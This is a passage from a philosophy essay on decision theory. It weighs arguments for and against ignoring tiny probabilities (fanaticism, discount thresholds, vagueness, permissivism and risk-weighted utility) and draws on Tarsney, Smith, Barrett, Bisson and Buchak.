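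The requirement is weaker for long shots. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent is 95% confident that the background total lies within 500 lives of a central value. She can do nothing or take an option with a 0.5 probability of causing one death and a probability *p* of saving two lives. The option has the higher expected value when *p* is above 0.25, and it dominates when *p* is above about 0.2523. If it would save 2,000 lives instead of two, it has the higher expected value when *p* is above 0.00025, but it dominates only when *p* is above about 0.003, or twelve times as high.

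Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a long shot with a probability *p* of saving an astronomical number. We can compare the options by how much each raises the chance that the world's total value reaches a given level. Saving one life makes a difference only if the world would otherwise fall short of that level by one life or less. If the donor is 50% confident that the background total lies within a range *N* lives wide, the probability of this is roughly 1 in *N* for levels near the middle of the range. The long shot cannot raise the chance of reaching any level by more than *p*, however many lives it would save. So if *p* is well below 1 in *N*, saving one life gives a better chance of reaching some levels, which means the long shot doesn't dominate and the donor may decline it.

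Tarsney estimates that *N* is at least a billion for someone who cares about total value, so the theory probably stops requiring long shots at a probability no higher than 10^-9. Even a prize of 10^52 lives barely changes this figure, but a larger certain benefit would raise it. By the same reasoning, the figure would be about a thousand times higher if the donor could save a thousand lives for certain. Someone who cares only about her own future has a much smaller *N*. If she is 50% confident that the number of happy days ahead of her falls within a given range of 10,000, and she could have one more for certain, the theory cannot require her to take a long shot with a probability well below 1 in 10,000.

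An agent's values and background uncertainty therefore determine where the requirement to take long shots ends, and she can't move that point at will. But the theory does not require her to refuse long shots below it. Suppose *N* is a billion and a donor must choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^52 lives. If she applies Buffon's threshold to the effects of her own choice, she will save the one life, which the theory forbids. If the chance were 10^-16, she would save the one life by applying Monton's threshold, and the theory would permit either choice. Her situation thus sets an upper limit on the threshold she may use, and she is free to choose any threshold below it.

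The free parameter is *N*, which depends on what the donor believes about the size of the universe. Observations have not set an upper limit on that size, so she needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. Tarsney borrows one from cosmologists, on which the probability of a finite universe with volume *V* is proportional to V^(−5/3). He admits that choosing a prior is difficult, and the same cosmologists considered a second prior that would assign even more probability to enormous universes. If *N* were above about 2 quadrillion, even Monton's threshold could be too high.

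If more than one prior is rational, donors with the same evidence and values can differ in *N*, so permissivism returns, but as permissivism about beliefs. A donor can't make *N* smaller just because she would like to refuse a long shot, since she would have to become more confident about how much value the universe contains.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a general requirement to refuse sufficiently long shots conflicts with very plausible principles, such as that preferences should not be circular. He recommends a middle position that doesn't require agents to be fanatical or to refuse such long shots. This conflicts with Monton's claim that everybody should discount. Tarsney also has an article on background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, forthcoming in *Noûs*. Its subtitle mentions only moral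 decision-making, while the 2019 paper's subtitle referred to a general decision theory.

### How much explanation a possibility would need

Martin Smith proposes that an agent may ignore possibilities because they are abnormal rather than because they are improbable. A possibility is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation given the agent's evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, something must have gone wrong, perhaps a breakdown or roadworks. If your opponent at poker beats your three of a kind, you have been unlucky, but the loss needs no special explanation.

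Smith supports this with two ways of getting painkillers for a friend who has a headache. One is to drive to the pharmacy, with a tiny probability of killing someone on the way. The other is to enter an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death. Most people would drive but would refuse the lottery, even if it had so many tickets that the drive was more likely to kill someone. A probability threshold cannot explain this, since any threshold that let them ignore the risk of the drive would also let them ignore the smaller risk of the lottery. On Smith's theory, they may ignore the fatal accident because it would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but they must not ignore the fatal ticket because it could come up as easily as any other.

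Smith gives the most normal possibilities a degree of abnormality of 0, the next most normal a degree of 1, and so on. The agent ignores every possibility whose degree is above a threshold *t* and otherwise proceeds as in naive discounting. The degree of "either A or B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B, because explaining the easier one is enough to explain why one of them happened. This prevents an agent from making a possibility negligible by dividing it into many small parts, which naive discounting allows.

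The evidence determines how abnormal each possibility is, but not how abnormal it must be for an agent to ignore it. Smith discusses who should set this threshold, *t*, for a version of his theory that uses probabilities. He suggests that it can be "another input into the decision procedure", and that people can find it by judging which preferences are rational. He offers no further method for finding it.

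Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, who are sceptical of every such threshold, have raised three objections to the theory. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to them. One objection, which resembles Kosonen's complaint about the free ticket, is that the theory allows an agent to choose the worse of two options that differ only in an abnormal state. Smith suggests that ordinary expected utility could break the tie, much as the tails do in tail discounting.

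Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the theory would let people ignore abnormal risks that are easy to manage, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone who is booking a trip and has no rash, fever or known tick bite may reasonably ignore the possibility of having the disease. If she finds a tick bite, the disease would need less explanation, and she might then have to consider it, "depending on where we set the threshold". The bite changes the evidence in the same way for anyone who finds one, so two people who disagree about whether to consider the disease may differ only in *t*.

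The last objection is that some possibilities are too serious to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith answers that high levels need no special explanation if all we know is that the average is low, but would need one if the materials had passed thorough tests. He accepts, though, that an agent may ignore some terrible possibilities, such as the chance that taking one of two routes to the grocer's leads to a collision with a diplomat's car and so to nuclear war. He also lets the agent take that chance into account, because he counts maximising ordinary expected utility as rational too. So an agent can decide whether to ignore abnormal possibilities at all, even if *t* is not up to her.

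Smith raises a case against his own view that shows how much can depend on *t*. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any of them fails. Inspectors have tested each support, so each failure would be abnormal. The failure of at least one is no more normal than the failure of the one that is easiest to explain. So if *t* allows a resident to ignore the failure of each support, it also allows her to ignore the collapse of the roof. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. She could avoid ignoring this risk by using a higher *t* for this decision, but Smith acknowledges that this would look ad hoc without an independent reason.

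The theory does not help with the St. Petersburg game either. Fifty tails in a row are no more abnormal than any other sequence of fifty flips, so the player has no justification for ignoring the largest prizes.

A defender of uniqueness can still say that people are not free to choose a value just because a theory leaves it unspecified. Newton's law of gravitation does not specify how strong gravity is, but physicists measure its strength rather than choose it. Perhaps *t* also has one correct value, and we measure it by making judgments about cases. For this to be convincing, careful people's judgments would have to converge, as measurements do. Smith builds his degrees of abnormality from a ranking of possibilities, and a ranking does not indicate where to draw a line. If two people agreed on the ranking but drew the line in different places, it is unclear what either could find out that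 would show the other to be wrong.

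## The objection to every threshold, and the reply that the threshold is vague

Perhaps careful people draw the line in different places because there is no right place for it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that no probability is low enough for a rational agent to treat the risks below it as different in kind from those above it. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson also rejects thresholds, and goes further by defending fanaticism. Barrett reports his warning that people's first intuitions about small probabilities may be wrong because they are prone to biases. If so, the fact that fanaticism seems foolish at first matters less than whether the alternatives are worse.

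### The continuum argument

Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you a 0.99 probability of saving ten lives instead. Most people would accept, because saving nine more lives is worth a 1% risk of failure. Each later offer multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by 10, so the second offer is about a 0.98 probability of saving a hundred. The expected number of lives saved grows almost tenfold at each step.

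| Step | Probability of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 100 |
| 69 | about 0.5 | 10^69 |
| 917 | just under 1 in 10,000 | 10^917 |
| 3,506 | just under 1 in 2 quadrillion | 10^3506 |
| 6,000 | about 6 × 10^-27 | 10^6000 |

Each offer seems better than the one before. "Better than" also seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If so, the offer at step 6,000 is better than saving one life for certain, although it will almost certainly save nobody. We can make the final probability as small as we like by adding more steps, and we can start from any sure good, so the argument leads to fanaticism.

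The argument doesn't depend on these exact numbers, only on there being some percentage by which one can always cut the probability and make up for it with a large enough prize. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies that there is no such percentage, and they show that every theory must be timid, fanatical or intransitive. In their version, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a 0.999 probability of ten years. She dies shortly after making 50,000 such trades, which left her with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

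Giving up transitivity would block the argument, but it would also allow circular preferences, which can expose an agent to money pumps. Someone who keeps transitivity and uses a threshold has to be timid. With Monton's threshold, she accepts the first 3,505 offers and refuses the next one, no matter how large its prize. That offer would lower her probability of success from about 5.03 × 10^-16 to about 4.98 × 10^-16. Barrett quotes Wilkinson's complaint that people like her are "absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability".

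She might answer that the change is not so tiny, because when a gamble could save 10^3505 lives, even a 1% cut in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which no change can reduce the number of lives saved by more than one. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 probability of drawing a golden ticket, which would start a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is surely an improvement. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault develops, and so on. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10^1003 lives, or nobody if the fault develops. If every redesign was an improvement, a 0.099 probability of saving 10^1003 lives is better than a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000.

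An agent who uses tail discounting will reject even the first redesign if the probability of drawing the ticket is just above her threshold. Suppose she uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and the probability of drawing the ticket is 1.005 in 10,000. She counts the original machine's outcome in full. The redesigned machine has only a 0.995 in 10,000 probability of saving 10,000 lives, so she ignores that outcome and is left with a chance of about one in a million of saving 999. She prefers the original machine, even though, if she draws the ticket, the new machine will save ten times as many lives in 99 cases out of 100 and one fewer in the other.

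### Long shots above the threshold

Beckstead and Thomas also object that discounting doesn't get rid of fanaticism. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, any sure good is still worse than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize. An agent who finds the long shot objectionable at 1 in 100,000 will hardly find it sensible at 1.1 in 100,000. They see no way to set a threshold that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

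The lower the threshold, the more of these long shots still count. Suppose a donor can either save all 8 billion people now alive or take a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10^25 people. Under Monton's threshold, the chance counts in full and is worth an expected 10 billion lives, so she must take it and let the 8 billion die. Most people who reject fanaticism do so because of choices like this. Monton's threshold would rule this one out only if the chance were less than half as large.

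With Buffon's threshold, she would save the 8 billion. But she would still give them up for a 1 in 9,000 chance of saving 100 trillion, an expected 11 billion lives. Raising the threshold also means ignoring larger risks, which leads to a different objection.

### Small risks to many people

Lundgren and Stefánsson mainly discuss ordinary risks, such as those from chemicals. They argue that a threshold cannot be the same in every context. If 100 people each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, probably nobody will die. The philosopher Martin Peterson, who proposed a vague threshold in 2002, wrote that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a world of 10^20 people, where about 100 million would die if everybody ran that risk.

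A threshold that depends on the number of people exposed leads to a dilemma. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a 1 in 100 million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the probability that it kills anybody is about 1 in 100,000, so a council that uses Buffon's threshold ignores the risk and approves the chemical. If 500,000 such towns do the same, 500 million people are exposed and about five of them can be expected to die. Together, the councils have ignored a probability of over 99% that at least one person dies.

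The alternative is to apply the threshold to everyone at once. A regulator would then have to consider the whole population, including future people, and every other chemical that might be introduced. Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody could do this, and it would defeat one purpose of ignoring small risks, which is to make decisions easier. If decision-makers may choose between the local and the global approach, the same chemical can be both acceptable and unacceptable. Maximising expected utility avoids the conflict because expected harms add up to the same total whether they are assessed locally or globally. If each council counts an expected hundred-thousandth of a death, the total for 500,000 towns is five expected deaths.

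This dilemma is most serious for high thresholds. With Monton's threshold, a group could ignore the chemical only if its chance of killing anyone in the group was below 1 in 2 quadrillion. It would then take about 2 quadrillion such groups, far more than the number of people on Earth, to produce one expected death. A threshold this low therefore avoids the dilemma in practice, but it does not exclude the long shots that trouble Beckstead and Thomas. A threshold high enough to exclude most of them ignores risks that add up to real deaths. Letting each agent choose her own threshold does not remove this conflict, because she must still accept one of the two problems.

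### Dominance

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, the committee must count the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if such a child comes. It therefore dominates the other paint, and a theory of rational choice ought to recommend it.

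Tail discounting does recommend the safe paint, because of the tie-break. But the tie-break no longer applies if the safe paint costs a cent more, just as it didn't apply to the dying man once his pill cost a dollar.

Isaacs used dominance against Nicholas Smith in a different way. He argued in *Mind* in 2016 that unless Smith's principle violates dominance, it must permit people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith questioned whether his view has this implication, which depends on whether it makes sense to consider infinite decisions. He also argued that the implication would be acceptable. Smith can accept it more easily than Monton could, because Smith only permits people to discount tiny probabilities, so his view would permit foolish risks without recommending them.

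A discounter can try to answer any awkward case by saying that the threshold should be lower there. Martin Smith says something like this for his theory of abnormal risks, which always lets the agent set the threshold low enough to include a particular outcome. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the principle then lets people exclude almost anything they think they should exclude, so it does not help them decide what to exclude. This is a good objection to choosing a new threshold for each decision. It applies less to Monton's view, because he thinks a person's threshold should stay the same across contexts.

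### Barrett's vague threshold

Barrett argues that the continuum argument rests on a sorites, the ancient puzzle about removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. If it never does, we can go on until one grain is left and must still call it a heap. Nobody accepts this conclusion. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but they agree that it does, and that it seems convincing because "heap" is vague.

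According to Barrett, each step of the continuum argument relies on two assumptions. The first, which Barrett accepts, is that a much larger prize makes up for a slightly lower probability, provided that neither probability is negligible. The second is that cutting a non-negligible probability by 1% never makes it negligible. This seems true at any particular step, just as removing any particular grain seems not to destroy a heap. But if it were true at every step, no probability above zero would be negligible. We can reject the series as a whole without identifying the step that fails.

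The view that the threshold is vague also correctly predicts what people think about the offers. When both probabilities are clearly large enough to matter, the slightly less likely but much larger prize should seem better. When one probability clearly matters and the other is clearly negligible, the long shot should not seem better. In between, no single step should look like the place to stop. Fanatics think each step is an improvement, which explains why it looks like one, but they have to treat the widespread feeling that the last offer is worse than the first as a mistake.

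Barrett doubts that vagueness is much of a problem, since other norms are vague too. A parent who looks away from a small child for a moment is not negligent, and one who looks away for an hour may well be, but no exact number of seconds separates the two. Exact thresholds also seem faintly ridiculous, because hardly anyone could believe that Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 is the right threshold and that 1 in 144,769 is not.

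A fanatic can still object to the comparison with heaps. Everybody agrees that one grain of sand is not a heap, but the fanatic denies that any probability above zero is negligible, so the series of probabilities has no agreed end point. Beckstead and Thomas add that there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities, but that proves little by itself, because some people are bald even though there is no natural boundary between few and many hairs. Because the end point is disputed, Barrett's reply lets people who already believe that some probabilities are negligible keep that belief without naming the step that fails, but it gives others no new reason to adopt it, apart from the intuitions that fanatics distrust.

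Making the threshold vague doesn't remove the fanaticism above it either. Beckstead and Thomas allow that it might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. But suppose a 1 in 1,000 probability of saving lives clearly matters. Then the first 687 steps of the series all involve probabilities that clearly matter, so each step is an improvement by Barrett's principle. A chance of just over 1 in 1,000 of saving 10^687 lives is therefore better than saving one life for certain. We could start the series with 8 billion lives instead of one and reach a similar result. Anyone who thinks it reckless to let 8 billion people die for such a chance needs an explanation other than vagueness.

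The towns are a problem for a vague threshold too. If the risk to each town is clearly negligible, it does not matter how vague the boundary is, because no council faces a risk near it.

### A threshold that moves within a range

*In Defense of Timidity* also builds on Peterson's idea of a vague threshold. Its author, according to the announcement of McGill's *Work-in-Progress Session* (2024), is Keven Bisson, a doctoral student in philosophy. The paper proposes a "range threshold", which has a fixed starting point and can move within set limits. In Bisson's example, the starting point is one in a trillion, and the limits are one in a billion and one in a quadrillion. Probabilities above the upper limit always count, and those below the lower limit never do.

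Bisson takes this from contextualism, the view that the boundary of a vague word depends on context. A six-foot man is tall among Canadians but short among professional basketball players. Similarly, the available options can affect where the threshold should be. An agent may move it if a gamble just below it has a far higher expected value than one above it, or if two gambles offer similar prizes with almost the same probability but fall on opposite sides of it. She should also ignore prizes that are too small to matter.

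These rules deal with one of Wilkinson's examples, in which a gamble just above the threshold would save someone from a mosquito bite, while a gamble just below it has a payoff of 10^100. With a fixed threshold, the agent must prefer the chance of avoiding the bite. Bisson's rules let her reach the sensible answer, either by ignoring the bite as trivial or by lowering the threshold slightly so that the larger prize counts.

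The limits of the range lead to a new problem. Consider three options:

- saving one life for certain;
- a 1.1 in a quadrillion chance of saving 10^30 lives;
- a 0.9 in a quadrillion chance of saving 10^40 lives.

The probability of saving 10^30 lives is inside the range, and that gamble has a vastly higher expected value than saving one life, so an agent who makes the adjustment will prefer it to the certain life. The probability of saving 10^40 lives is below the range, so she must prefer the certain life to that gamble. When she compares the two gambles, both probabilities are below the starting point of one in a trillion. The only outcome that counts in either gamble is saving nobody, so they tie. Bisson uses tail discounting, which breaks the tie by expected value, so she prefers the chance of saving 10^40 lives. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. Bisson sets aside theories that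 give up transitivity, but a threshold that moves from one comparison to another seems to give it up as well.

Bisson also proposes replacing the sudden drop at the threshold with a smooth curve. The agent multiplies a prize's value by a weight that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the prize becomes less probable. This removes the jump, but the curve has to reach zero somewhere. Just above that point the weight is still positive, so a large enough prize can outweigh any sure good, whereas at or below that point no prize can. If the curve never reached zero, every long shot would keep some weight and fanaticism would return. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes to represent an agent's risk attitude.

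The rules also create a problem for Bisson's conclusion that individuals have no duty to give to projects that might benefit people in the far future. The paper cites Kosonen's estimate that a $4,000 donation has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing human extinction from a pandemic in the next hundred years. That chance is below Bisson's starting point but inside the range, and the argument for such donations is that their expected value is far higher than that of saving one life now. The rules therefore allow the donor to lower her threshold until the chance counts. Bisson could reply that the donor does not have to lower it, but that would leave the choice to her and make the theory a form of permissivism.

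### Vagueness and permission

A vague threshold and a range of permitted thresholds can each explain why sensible people keep disagreeing about small risks. Peterson thought people could not agree whether a lifetime risk of one in a million was negligible because the threshold is vague and this risk is a borderline case. A permissivist can say instead that people have different thresholds and that each is right to use their own.

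Consider again the choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion. Suppose first that everyone has the same vague threshold, that probabilities above one in a million clearly matter, and that those below one in a quadrillion are clearly negligible. One in a billion is then a borderline case, so for everyone it is indeterminate whether the chance counts, and therefore which option is better. If one donor insists that the chance is negligible and another insists that it isn't, both claim more precision than the threshold has.

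Suppose instead that rational agents may adopt any threshold between 1 in a million and 1 in a quadrillion. Ana adopts 1 in 10 million and Ben adopts 1 in a trillion. Ana should save the thousand because the chance falls below her threshold, while Ben should take the chance because it is above his. Each has a determinate answer, but their answers differ.

The two views also disagree about what counts as a mistake. If Ana takes the gamble without changing her threshold, a permissivist can criticise her for acting against it, even though Ben would be right to take the same gamble. If the threshold is vague and the chance is borderline, she makes no clear mistake whichever option she takes. A permissivist adviser could ask Ana for her threshold and work out what she should do, but an adviser who believed in a single vague threshold would learn nothing useful from her answer unless it was evidence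 about where the borderline cases lie.

Vagueness alone doesn't imply that people may do as they like in borderline cases, though that may be good advice. The vagueness of "tall", for example, doesn't by itself entitle each of us to decide how tall a person must be to count as tall. And if Ana may ignore the chance only because there is no answer, she has no reason to stick to 1 in 10 million the next time a borderline case comes up. A permissivist like Monton, by contrast, expects her to have a threshold of her own and keep to it.

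Permissivism, however, seems to need some vagueness at the ends of the permitted range. Suppose the upper end were exactly 1 in 10,000. Someone who ignored everything below 1 in 10,001 would be rational, but someone who ignored everything below 1 in 9,999 would not. That is no easier to believe than an exact threshold for everybody. The range also faces a sorites. If a threshold is reasonable, one that is 1% higher seems reasonable too, and after enough steps we would have to allow people to ignore every probability below one half. Monton's phrase "within reason" suggests a blurred boundary, and he would do well to accept one. A theory might fix one end exactly, as Tarsney's would fix the upper end for a donor whose beliefs about the rest of the world were perfectly precise, but nobody's beliefs are that precise.

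The range of rational thresholds can have vague ends without every agent's threshold being vague. Chloe, the donor whose threshold is 10^-20, may be a borderline case, with no determinate answer to whether she is rational, but she can still work out exactly which chances to ignore. Ana and Ben are well inside the range, so the vagueness at its ends doesn't affect them. The continuum argument still applies to them, because each has an exact threshold and so must refuse some particular offer, whatever the prize. They can explain why they stop at that step by pointing to the thresholds they adopted, but they can't use Barrett's explanation that there is no particular step at which to stop.

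## Whether choosing within a permitted range is arbitrary

Ana's threshold of 1 in 10 million explains why she saves a thousand people instead of gambling. But a permissivist admits that she could just as rationally have adopted Ben's threshold of 1 in a trillion. A critic will ask why she didn't, and if she has no answer, her threshold looks arbitrary.

Rethink Priorities points out that calling a threshold arbitrary can mean two things. It may mean only that thresholds differ between people or contexts, which is a weak objection to a theory about how people can get what they want. The more serious objection is that nobody, including the agent herself, could give a reason for setting the threshold at one value rather than another.

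### Small differences, large stakes and convenient excuses

The mildest version of the complaint is that Ana can't explain why her threshold is 1 in 10 million and not 1 in 11 million, since any reason for one supports the other about equally. Many sensible choices are like this. A baker who takes her bread out after 40 minutes doesn't have to explain why she didn't wait another second. Anyone who thinks a single exact threshold is correct for everybody has more to explain than Ana does, because they must say why the nearby thresholds are wrong, and she doesn't think they are.

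But a threshold can determine who lives, whereas the baker's extra second makes no difference to the bread. When Ana and Ben choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion, Ben thinks Ana's threshold loses nine thousand lives in expectation, while Ana thinks Ben is letting a thousand people die for nothing. If neither has a reason for their threshold, whether those thousand people live depends on an arbitrary choice.

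The freedom to choose a threshold is also easy to abuse. Suppose a mine owner learns that a tunnel has a 1 in 20,000 chance of collapsing this year and that repairs would be expensive. He has never thought about thresholds, but he reads Buffon, adopts a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and leaves the tunnel unrepaired. If that threshold is within the permitted range, a permissivist seems unable to criticise him. If it is too high to be permitted, we can change the example so that the tunnel is less likely to collapse and he adopts a lower threshold within the range.

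Jacob Bernoulli had a similar worry. In a passage quoted in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, from a book published posthumously in 1713, he wanted the authorities to settle whether moral certainty requires a probability of 99/100 or 999/1000, so that "a judge would not be able to favor one side". His remedy prevents abuse by taking the choice away from the individual. A milder remedy would let people choose their own threshold, but only before they know which decisions they will want it to justify.

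Scientists also choose a threshold when they test hypotheses. A researcher who uses a significance level of 5% rejects a hypothesis if a result at least as extreme as hers would occur no more than 5% of the time if the hypothesis were true. Nothing makes 5% special, and particle physicists usually demand about 1 in 3.5 million before they announce a discovery. Rethink Priorities compares a threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities to a significance level, since both involve accepting some mistakes in return for a policy that works well most of the time. The comparison suggests that a somewhat arbitrary threshold can be useful if people set it in advance. A researcher who picks the level after seeing her results can reject almost any hypothesis she dislikes. But significance levels are usually shared by a whole field, so they are a better model for Bernoulli's public threshold than for Monton's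 personal one.

### Thresholds as risk attitudes

Permissivists can also reply that some decision theorists already let rational people differ in how they respond to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to treat both as getting less utility from the second cup than from the first. Lara Buchak distinguishes them in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) by adding a risk function, which represents how much weight an agent gives to the better and worse results of a gamble.

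To apply her theory, we rank the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on up to Pₙ, and r is the risk function. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function must give 0 a weight of 0 and 1 a weight of 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If the second coffee drinker has r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0 + (0.25 × 2) = 0.5 cups to her, so she takes the certain cup.

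A threshold can be written as a risk function too. Let r(p) be 0 when p is below the threshold *t*, 1 when p is above 1 − *t*, and p in between. This function meets all of Buchak's conditions, and an agent with this function ignores very unlikely gains and very unlikely losses. With Buffon's threshold, she values the St. Petersburg game at $15, which is the $2 she is sure to win plus $1 for each of the 13 improvements probable enough to count. If rational people may have different risk functions, it would be strange to insist that they all use the same threshold.

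But this argument permits more than Monton wants. Buchak's conditions allow a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1, so the agent cares only about the worst outcome. They also allow thresholds close to one half, which Monton would surely exclude, and r(p) = p, which makes the agent an expected utility maximiser, something Monton thinks nobody should be. The comparison with risk attitudes therefore supports something closer to Smith's permission to discount.

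A threshold is also an odd risk attitude, because it makes no allowance for caution about probabilities above it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of choosing between $990 for certain and a gamble with a 0.001 chance of winning $1 million and a 0.999 chance of losing $10. The gamble has an expected value of $990.01, but someone might reasonably refuse it because she would almost certainly lose. With the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble is worth about −$9 to her. With Buffon's threshold, or any other below 1 in 1,000, she has to take it for an extra cent.

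Ignoring unlikely losses is not cautious either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the risk function as dividing concern among one's possible future selves. A cautious person cares less about the luckiest selves, and a bold person cares less about the unluckiest. An agent with a threshold ignores a few at both extremes and treats the rest equally. She could ignore only the lucky ones by setting r(p) to 0 when p is below *t* and to p otherwise. She would then refuse to pay a mugger who promised a fortune but might pay one who threatened torture, because she would still count the tiny chance of a terrible loss.

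A critic may say that the threshold is a mistake about probabilities rather than a risk attitude. In most decisions, someone who ignores a chance of one in a quadrillion acts just like someone who believes the event is impossible. Barrington observes that an agent who excludes a state of the world will refuse every bet on it, because she has given it a probability of zero. An ordinary risk attitude lowers the price a person will pay for a bet, but rarely to zero.

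Whether ignoring a tiny probability is a mistake depends partly on what a degree of belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think an agent's bets determine her probabilities, while others take degrees of belief as basic. If bets determine her probabilities, an agent who would never bet on a possibility gives it a probability of zero, which is a mistake if her evidence supports a higher one. If degrees of belief are basic, she can believe the chance is one in a quadrillion and still decide not to act on it. Nicholas Smith describes discounting in this second way, as "treating the probabilities as zero for purposes of making the decision at hand".

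Her actions can also show the difference. With tail discounting, she accepts a free ticket even if its chance of winning is below her threshold. If she can have only one of two such tickets with the same prize, she takes the one more likely to win. Someone who thought winning was impossible would have no reason to do either. If new evidence raises the chance above her threshold, she also starts to count it, whereas the usual rule for updating on evidence never raises a probability of exactly zero. So a threshold need not be a mistake about probabilities, but this doesn't show that every threshold is reasonable.

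The comparison may also be weaker in ethics. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that we should think of each moral decision as part of a longer series. All but the most risk-averse people, Zhao claims, would prefer that we consistently choose the option with the highest expected value, and that preference should guide each choice. This argument is persuasive when enough of the gambles in the series are likely to pay off, but less so for long shots. Someone who takes a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance at each of the 2.9 million decisions in her life has only about a 1 in 700 million chance of a single success, so the whole series is almost as much of a long shot as one gamble.

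Defenders of expected utility theory, at least, can't easily object to unexplained differences, because their standard axioms require an upper limit on utility but don't determine where it lies. Two people with different limits can disagree about funding Barrett's research as sharply as two discounters. The defenders can reply that people with different utilities have different values, whereas Ana and Ben have the same values. Buchak's theory is more useful to the permissivist because it allows people to disagree even when their utilities and probabilities are the same. But it gives up Independence, so it helps only against critics who are also willing to give up Independence.

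### Picking when reasons run out

Perhaps Ana doesn't need a reason for her threshold. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option for a reason from picking one when there is no reason to prefer it. A shopper who wants a tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take one, but no reason to take any particular one. It would be silly to wait for such a reason, so she picks a tin, and nobody thinks she is irrational.

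The shopper can do this because she doesn't care which tin she gets. But two thresholds can lead to very different results, and the thousand people whom Ana saves and Ben doesn't would care which one was chosen.

The reply works better for thresholds that are close together. If Ana moved hers from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11 million, only decisions involving a probability between the two could change, and she might never face one. She can treat these thresholds much as the shopper treats the tins. But she can't extend this to Ben's threshold by taking many small steps, because small differences can add up to one that matters. A shopper who might not mind paying one more cent for her soup would still mind paying a thousand dollars more.

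A permissivist can also argue that people may rationally pick between options that differ a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who must choose between a military career and the priesthood. She may prefer neither, yet she isn't indifferent between them, because a slightly higher military salary wouldn't make her prefer the military. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. She can rationally choose either career, even though her whole life will be different depending on which she picks.

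Thresholds resemble careers in this respect. A higher threshold protects better against long shots that will almost certainly fail, and a lower one makes overlooking something important less likely. Both are real reasons, but there may be no exact rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Even then, Ana and Ben each have a good reason for the threshold they chose, though their reasons differ.

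But if this is right, it isn't clear why Ana should adopt one threshold and keep to it. The encyclopedia also describes a rule for incommensurable options that allows an agent to choose any option that some permissible ranking puts first. If we apply this rule to the rankings given by the permitted thresholds, Ana may either save the thousand or take the gamble, because each option comes first under at least one of those thresholds.

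None of this helps the mine owner, because he isn't picking. He chose Buffon's threshold because it saved him money, which is the wrong kind of reason. A permissivist can therefore criticise how he chose it while accepting that someone else could rationally have the same threshold. It is harder to say what he should do about the tunnel now, because if the threshold is within the permitted range, a person with better motives could rationally leave the tunnel alone.

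### The random pill

A similar dispute about belief has been going on for two decades. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make it rational for one person to believe something and for another to disbelieve it. The philosopher Roger White argued against this view in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror accepts that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could think the evidence over, or take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random. If both beliefs are rational, the pill seems as good a guide to the truth as careful thought. But forming beliefs this way would be absurd, so White concludes that the evidence cannot permit both.

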